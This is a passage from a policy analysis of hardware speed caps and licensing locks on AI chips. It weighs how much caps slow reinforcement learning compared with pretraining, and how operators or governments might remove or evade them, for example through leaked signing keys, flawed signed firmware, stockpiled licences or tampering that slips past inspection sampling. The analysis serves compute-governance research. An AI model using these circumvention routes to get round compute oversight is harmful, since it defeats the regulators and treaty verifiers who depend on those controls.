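Much of the variation in the share of training time spent on rollouts comes from the length of the answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a share of 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with answers of up to 32,000. In an early stage of the CantoneseLLM project, which used shorter answers, updates took 41% of the 30-billion-weight model's training time and rollouts only 23%.

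Several of these papers present ways to speed up rollouts, so their authors have a reason to test workloads where rollouts are slow. The rollout shares for Olmo 3 and CantoneseLLM are about as high, though their developers had less reason to choose such workloads.

Rollouts account for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. Under the accounting in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it, so rollouts use only a quarter of the FLOP if the model trains once on every token it generates. They take so long because decoding leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle.

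### Separate chips for generation and updates

Many developers put rollouts and updates on different chips. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the 32-billion-weight model with 20 servers of H100s for generation and 8 for updates. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using 16 chips for generation and 8 for updates, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a large group of H200 servers for generation and a small one for updates. Gao and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Alibaba trained a model with hundreds of billions of weights on more than 3,000 chips, using five for generation for every one used for updates.

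Rollouts and updates need not run on the same kind of chip. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026), three kinds of chip generate the rollouts while H800s compute the updates.

The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train on them need not be in the same country or belong to the same company. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools now called Grok Build, describes such a system in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts in data centres in the United States and Europe, with no direct connection to the training cluster. After each update, Cursor uploaded only the changes in the weights to cloud storage. For a model with a trillion weights, the compressed changes came to a few gigabytes.

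An inspector at one of those data centres would find chips doing only inference. Caps on the links between chips would slow the delivery of new weights, but perhaps not by much. Five gigabytes would take 83 minutes at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB/s and 40 seconds at Lucid Computing's looser limit. A link cap would slow the updates themselves more if they needed several pods. An inspector could also look for frequent small changes to the weights, which most inference services don't need.

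### A cap that slows only the updates

Suppose a run takes 30 days on 100 identical chips and rollouts account for 80% of the chip time, so 80 chips generate rollouts while 20 compute updates. A perfectly selective cap makes updates seven times slower, about the H20's disadvantage in arithmetic speed, without slowing rollouts.

If the operator keeps the same division of chips, the generating chips have to wait for the updates, and the run takes 210 days. The operator can shorten the run by moving chips from generation to updates. The total work rises from 100 units of chip time to 80 + (20 × 7) = 220, so with the best division the run takes 66 days, 2.2 times as long as without the caps. A pretraining run would still take 210 days because it has no rollouts.

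| Chips under the cap | Chips generating | Chips updating | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 30 days |
| All 100, same division as before | 80 | 20 | 210 days |
| All 100, best division | 36 | 64 | 66 days |
| 90, with the 10 uncapped chips on updates | 58 | 42 | 41 days |
| 80, with the 20 uncapped chips on updates | 80 | 20 | 30 days |

An operator with one uncapped chip in five would lose no time. The cap slows a run less when rollouts make up more of the work. Even with the best division of chips between rollouts and training updates, the run takes four times as long when rollouts are 50% of the work, but only 1.6 times as long when they are 90%.

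In some systems, the updating chips have time to spare even before anyone moves them. In the Olmo 3 run, they were idle about 75% of the time, so updates could have been four times slower without delaying anything. By that figure, a sevenfold slowdown would have made the run 75% longer. But another figure has generation taking about eight times as long as the matching update, in which case a sevenfold slowdown would have caused no delay. Cursor also found that the backward pass did not limit its system's speed, so it ran that pass in 8-bit numbers for stability and used 4-bit numbers for much of the forward pass.

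Real speed caps are less selective than the one in the example, because slow arithmetic also hurts prefill and large batches. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, at about the same total cost. On maths problems, which involved few turns and long answers, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. In a game with many turns, where the model had to keep reading new information, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

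A speed cap, however, would barely slow the last part of each batch. *EfficientRollout* (2026) gives an example in which 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds but the last took 123. For three quarters of that time, the chips were working on very few answers, and such small batches are memory-bound.

*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test close to the worked example. At rental prices, H20s generated rollouts 2.72 times as cheaply as H800s, while H800s did updates 3.12 times as cheaply. For a 7-billion-weight model on H800s, rollouts made up 79% of the cost per token, so by these figures the whole job should cost about the same on either chip. In full runs, however, H20s did only about half as much training as H800s for the same money, partly because updates scaled badly across many slow chips. A mixture of both chips did 31% to 50% more training for the same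 money than H800s alone.

The H20 therefore hinders reinforcement learning more than the simple calculation suggests when an operator has no other chips. But if the operator can get some faster chips for the updates, H20s are the better choice for much of the remaining work.

### Synthetic data and longer reasoning

AI developers also use inference outside reinforcement learning. They use existing models to write synthetic training data, such as worked solutions for a new model to imitate. For Olmo 3, generating this data took about 4.9 million chip-hours on AMD MI250Xs, counting each chip's two halves separately. Based on Morrison and colleagues' power estimates, this used about 2.0 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than the 1.9 gigawatt-hours used by all the final training runs.

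Somala's *Ban the H20* describes a loop in which reasoning models generate data that improves the next base model, which then becomes a better reasoning model. The data can also come from a competitor's models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. A cap would still slow training on such data, but not generating it.

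A trained model can also give better answers by reasoning for longer, without further training. IFP and Somala argue that this makes inference chips strategically important, and Somala adds that more inference would allow more AI systems to do research in parallel. Longer reasoning makes each use of the model more expensive, but Epoch AI, a research group, argues that this expense may not last because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly. A government that wanted to stop AI from becoming more capable would have to limit inference as well, which these caps are meant to avoid.

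### Where inference ends and training begins

Serving customers and generating rollouts can be the same activity. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses customers' reactions to its coding model as scores. The company collects billions of tokens from these conversations, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. Nothing the chip does while answering a customer determines whether the answer will later become training data.

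MIRI's draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, but a verifier would still have to decide which computing to include. If the verifier counted only the weight updates, it would leave out most of the chip time. To count rollouts too, it would have to know what happens to a model's outputs. If it counted every conversation that might become training data, it would classify the running of an ordinary chatbot as training.

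The choice matters less for the treaty's FLOP limits, because updates account for most of the arithmetic. The limits may be a bigger problem, because a useful amount of reinforcement learning can fit below them without any evasion, although leading companies use far more. The updates for Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens, or 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. Adding two FLOP per weight per token for the rollouts brings the total to 4.8 × 10^21. This is less than half the level at which the treaty would require approval for a training run, and about a twentieth of its limit for further training of older models.

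### Pretraining as the remaining obstacle

Defenders of caps can reply that reinforcement learning needs a good pretrained model to start from, and that caps would still slow pretraining by the full factor of seven. Cursor's experiments support the first claim. Its engineers gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also scored higher after it.

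Studies of how best to divide a training budget also give pretraining the largest share. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning eventually falls as the budget grows. The first result comes from very small models and the second from a simplified theory, so both are weak evidence about the best split for a leading company.

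Developers differ widely in how much computing they devote to reinforcement learning and other post-training. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model, the later stages, mostly reinforcement learning, took 8% of the chip-hours in the final runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, by contrast, states that the model's post-training used more computing than the pretraining of its base model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, attributes 18 months of progress at OpenAI, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, to post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift toward reinforcement learning across the leading companies.

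Pretraining still matters, though. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, and Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. These figures do not separate training from inference, so they do not show how much of a company's research a cap would slow.

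The effect of a cap thus depends mainly on whether a developer needs a new base model. Suppose the ideal cap in the worked example makes pretraining take 7 times as much chip time and reinforcement learning 2.2 times as much. A project that divided its chip time between the two as Olmo 3 did would need 6.6 times as much overall. If reinforcement learning accounted for half the chip time without the cap, the project would need 4.6 times as much. A developer who started from an existing model would need only 2.2 times as much, and anyone can already download capable models. Cursor built Composer 2 on one of these, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

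## Whether the cap itself could be removed

The estimates so far assume that the cap stays in place. An operator that owns the chips can keep them in its own building for years, and might find it cheaper to remove a cap than to train under one. Removing a cap like the H20's from 10,000 chips would shorten the example training run from 123 days to 18. How hard a cap would be to remove depends on where it sits.

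### Where a cap can sit

A cap is most secure when the manufacturer leaves calculating units out of the chip's design, because no software can restore them and the operator would have to make or buy a different chip. Caps that depend on the parts around the chip, such as slow memory, may be less secure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. One countermeasure is to have the parts check one another's identifiers and work only in combinations that the manufacturer sold.

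Designing a separate chip for each market is expensive, so chipmakers often build the full circuit and then permanently disable part of it by breaking microscopic fuses. Nvidia probably made the H20 this way, since its silicon is the same size as the H100's. To restore the disabled part, an operator would have to alter the silicon of every chip, or find a flaw in the circuits or software that read the fuses.

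A maker can also put a cap in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. This is the cheapest place to add one, and the maker could even do so on chips it has already sold. The H100 starts only if its firmware carries a valid cryptographic signature from Nvidia. To remove the cap, an operator would have to defeat that check, obtain the signing key, or find a flaw in firmware that Nvidia has already signed.

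| Where the cap sits | What the operator would have to defeat | Can the cap change later? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing circuits | Nothing to unlock; the operator needs other parts or another chip | No |
| Circuits disabled by fuses | The fuses on every chip, or whatever reads them | No |
| Firmware | The check that only the maker's current firmware can run | Yes, through an update |
| Expiring licence | The licence check, the usage meter or the mechanism that slows the chip | Yes, with each new licence |
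| Secure processor in a sealed enclosure | The enclosure's sensors, or the processor's own software | Yes, through a signed update |

A dynamic cap needs one of the last three. Its flexibility makes it easier to attack, because an operator can try to imitate any method an authority has for loosening the cap.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The only large commercial precedent for slowing one kind of work on a chip is a limit Nvidia put on gaming graphics cards. In early 2021, gamers could hardly find these cards because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half, while games ran at full speed. Nvidia said owners could not remove the limit because the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card), the firmware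 and the chip checked one another.

Nvidia's first mining limiter failed within about three weeks, when the company accidentally published a test driver that left it out. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. In May 2021 it began selling cards with a stronger limiter. By August, mining programs could restore these cards to about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022, about a year after the cards went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most of them. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

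Part of the problem was that the limiter had to recognise mining, so programmers could change the mining software until the limiter no longer reacted fully. A throttle triggered by a training classifier would have the same weakness, but a cap on all work would not, because it doesn't need to recognise what the chip is doing. This is why Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, expects a firmware lock for AI chips to be simpler to build than the mining limiter.

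The accidental driver is a more worrying precedent for data-centre chips. A signature shows that software came from the maker, but the maker may have released it by mistake, or it may have flaws. Signing keys can also leak. In early 2022, hackers who had broken into Nvidia demanded that the company remove the limiter, and published certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software.

In other respects, data-centre chips are easier to protect. Nvidia sold the gaming cards to millions of anonymous buyers whom nobody could inspect, and a single working program was enough to unlock most of the cards. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and sit mostly in large facilities with known owners. But a government trying to remove the cap would have far more money and expertise than the miners had. It would also have strong reason to keep a successful method secret, whereas NiceHash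 announced its own.

### Licences that expire

A cap could also tighten automatically unless an authority keeps renewing permission. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, who proposed the fixed set of linked chips, described such a system, called offline licensing, in 2024. The licence is a signed file that allows a certain amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence. In the RAND version, according to Ansari, an unlicensed chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has used a similar principle in Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee.

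The H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links. The RAND team suggested adding logic to compare each counter with a maximum set by the licence. A licence could then allow a chip many memory accesses but few FLOP, which suits small-batch decode.

An H100 that serves the 70-billion-weight example model to 16 users all day does about 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP. A daily allowance of that size would also cover six and a half hours of training at 40% utilisation. The licence would therefore hold back training about as much as a speed cap that left the same decode service intact, with the advantage of also limiting total FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas in FLOP.

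According to Ansari, reusing the existing counters is the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against a hostile owner. Engineers designed them to find faults in software, and firmware can access them.

Petrie's 2024 design is simpler. It measures use in clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, about eight days at the A100's clock speed. When the chip starts, it checks that the licence carries the regulator's signature, names this chip and has a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used. It then counts down the allowed cycles and halts at zero.

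Petrie estimated that a company could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and could deploy it within a year through a firmware update. The paper is frank about what could go wrong:

- If the maker ever signs a firmware version with a serious flaw, chips that have not yet moved past that version can exploit it indefinitely.
- The chip has to record used licences in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. It may have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. With 100 entries over five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days.
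- Owners could stockpile licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing new ones.
- Physical interference with the meter is hard to prevent. Several meters that check one another would make it harder.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes replacing the single lock with thousands. Each small "security block" controls some essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data across the chip. When the chip powers up, every block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence valid only for that number, so old licences can't be reused. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

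A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. The blocks need to store only a public key, which is of no use to an attacker. The design is mainly meant to resist a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government is a more ambitious goal. Ansari doubts the transistor estimate, because circuits that resist eavesdropping and deliberate electrical faults need extra space.

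Petrie acknowledges that chip designers would have to cooperate and that new hardware takes years to reach the market. Faulty blocks could stop legitimate work. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could license any number of chips, which would defeat all the blocks at once. Using different keys for different batches of chips, or requiring several parties to sign, would limit the damage.

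### A secure processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, move enforcement to a second processor beside the AI chip. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a design in which instructions must pass through this processor before the AI chip can load them. The processor could calculate the maximum number of FLOP a program will need, or apply rules that several governments have signed. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) also covers encrypted links between chips and, as a minimal rule, a maximum cluster size.

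Scher and Thiergart suggest that such a processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the operator declared. This would be much more precise than a cap, because a processor that can inspect the program and the weights could slow training without slowing prefill.

The processor sits in an enclosure with sensors. If someone breaks in, the system erases its secret keys or blows fuses that disable the chip. To get around this, an operator would have to enter without setting off the sensors or find a flaw in the processor's software. Such flaws are a real possibility. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors.

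*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists practical difficulties with the enclosure. AI chips give off hundreds of watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without leaving an opening for tools. It also keeps staff from reaching the parts inside to repair them. The sensors need power even during shipping, unless the cryptographic key is derived from tiny irregularities in the enclosure's material, which any intrusion would change. False alarms could also disable chips. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in 100 years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about two a week.

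James Petrie and the other FlexHEG designers are confident that some version would work, but concede, in a passage Ansari quotes, that "early versions may need to compromise on security". They expect strong physical protection to take several years. They also think fully automatic checking on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as a violation of sovereignty. Ansari adds that using one guard processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through one would slow the chip.

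### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rates governance mechanisms on a four-step scale, from those that governments could use now to those that exist only as concepts.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Limits on cluster size, imposed from outside the chip | Near-term |
| FLOP meters on the chip | Needs research and development |
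| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG processors | Needs research and development |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Needs research and development; speculative politically |
| Link limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative |

For on-chip meters, Ansari relies on an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that development at a leading chip firm would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. The total is five and a half to eight years.

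Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one form of FlexHEG, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips. The two estimates are closer than they look. Fitting a processor to an existing server avoids waiting for a new generation of chips, but the early versions would compromise on security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart also thought that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research.

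They made an exception for inspections, which could begin at once and can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. If a restriction is in firmware or on the chip, the chip's owner can try to remove it in private for as long as the chip lasts. If the owner succeeds, the chip may still report that the restriction is working, and the same method may work on every chip of that type. Inspectors do not have to rely on the chip's reports, and an operator who shuts them out alerts the other side.

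The RAND team found that the H100's existing security features, which Nvidia built to isolate cloud customers from one another, do not protect the chip from physical attack. Inspectors could look for tampering, but inspection is labour-intensive and they cannot watch every chip all the time. Inspection works best alongside a restriction that leaves traces when someone breaks it.

### Evidence of tampering

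No relevant attacker could alter a tamper-proof chip, whereas an attacker could alter a tamper-evident chip but would leave signs that an inspector would notice quickly and cheaply. Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, likewise thinks that chips might not need to be fully tamper-proof where inspectors can occasionally visit.

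Whether the cap could be removed depends on what the attacker can do. A company that wants to avoid licence fees will mostly attack software, and signed firmware can stop much of that. A well-funded criminal group could also try electrical interference or measure a chip's power use to learn its secrets. A government laboratory can edit the circuits of an individual chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. With 1,000 security blocks on each chip, removing the cap from 10,000 chips could take millions of precise edits.

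But an operator may not need thousands of uncapped chips. At 40% utilisation, 80 uncapped H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year. Suppose those 80 are in a facility of 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine chips at random and always recognise tampering. They would have to examine about 370 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. To reach the limit in 29 days, the operator would have to alter about 1,000 chips, and inspectors would need to examine only about 30 for the same chance of finding one.

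Checking a seal on each of 370 chips would take modest effort. But taking 370 H100s apart would destroy about $10 million worth of hardware, so evidence of tampering needs to be visible from the outside.

Ansari is more concerned that a government might interfere during design or manufacture, since one hidden flaw would then appear in every chip in a production run. Seals would not reveal it, because nobody would have tampered with the finished chips. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of new chips to check that they match it.

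### Chips outside the scheme

A cap does not affect chips that never receive it. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If every new chip were capped from today and that growth continued, uncapped chips would provide less than 4% of the total computing power after four years, even if none were retired. They would still have as much computing power as all of today's Nvidia chips. If a treaty slowed chip production, the uncapped share would fall much more slowly.

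A small share of uncapped chips can be enough for some work. In the reinforcement learning example, an operator with one uncapped chip in five was not slowed down. A government would therefore have to bring old chips into monitored facilities or find ways to restrict them. Firmware updates and FlexHEG processors might work on existing hardware, but the owner has to install them. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty.

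Smuggled chips would escape that pressure. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In March, US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Licences would be more useful than fixed caps against smuggling, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, whereas one with a fixed cap would work as well as any other capped chip.

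Chips that a country makes for itself leave a bigger gap. The United States can require Nvidia to add a lock, but not Huawei. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key equipment and another that recent Chinese chips are approaching the performance of Western ones. If production spreads to more countries, fewer chips will come from companies that any one government can regulate. A few manufacturers still dominate, but that may last only about as long as it takes to develop secure locks. A treaty that included China could require caps on Chinese chips too, but other countries would then need access to Chinese factories to check that the chips were capped.

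### Backdoors, blackmail and trust

Nvidia says publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A mechanism that lets a regulator slow a chip could also let a hacker do so, and an attack on the licensing authority could stop chips across a country. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authority's keys, the chips could never receive another licence. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair a broken connection.

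A government could also misuse the power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s so that officials could listen to encrypted calls. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. A remote limit on AI chips need not reveal what they are computing, but it would let the country that controls the licences put pressure on every country that imports the chips. Ansari considers this objection political and thinks better engineering cannot remove it.

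The usual reply is to divide control among several governments. Petrie mentions requiring two thirds of the approved regulators to sign for the chips to keep running. With nine regulators, six would have to agree, so no single country could switch off a rival's chips. But because the chips stop by default, any four regulators could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring a majority to stop the chips would prevent this, but it would also let an operator's allies protect it. No one has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

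Vendors worry that locks will drive buyers elsewhere. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Supporters of locks reply that outsiders could audit the security processor if it used an open-source design, and that a trustworthy lock might let Nvidia sell chips that export rules would otherwise forbid. Neither point would help much with a buyer who expects the American government to misuse the lock.

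A fixed cap avoids most of these problems because it has no key to steal and no remote control to misuse, and nobody can tighten it after the chip is sold. But nobody can loosen it either, even for a hospital that needs more computing power or after a treaty ends.

### Chip security law in the United States

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which concerns where chips are rather than how fast they run. A draft from that July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted on-site audits, certification by American companies, or location checks in which a chip answers signals from a server at a known place. The chip's response time limits how far it can be from the server.

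CSIS described a version of the bill that could eventually lead to mandatory throttling. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a passage stating that the law does not require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. This answers Nvidia's objection to the bill. But with that wording, the bill also could not be used to require a cap, because a cap is meant to hinder a chip.

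Even location tracking has met resistance. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

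The annual defence bill now includes the Chip Security Act, export bans on Nvidia's newest chips and further limits on chipmaking equipment (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). A senior House Republican released the text on December 8, 2026, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).
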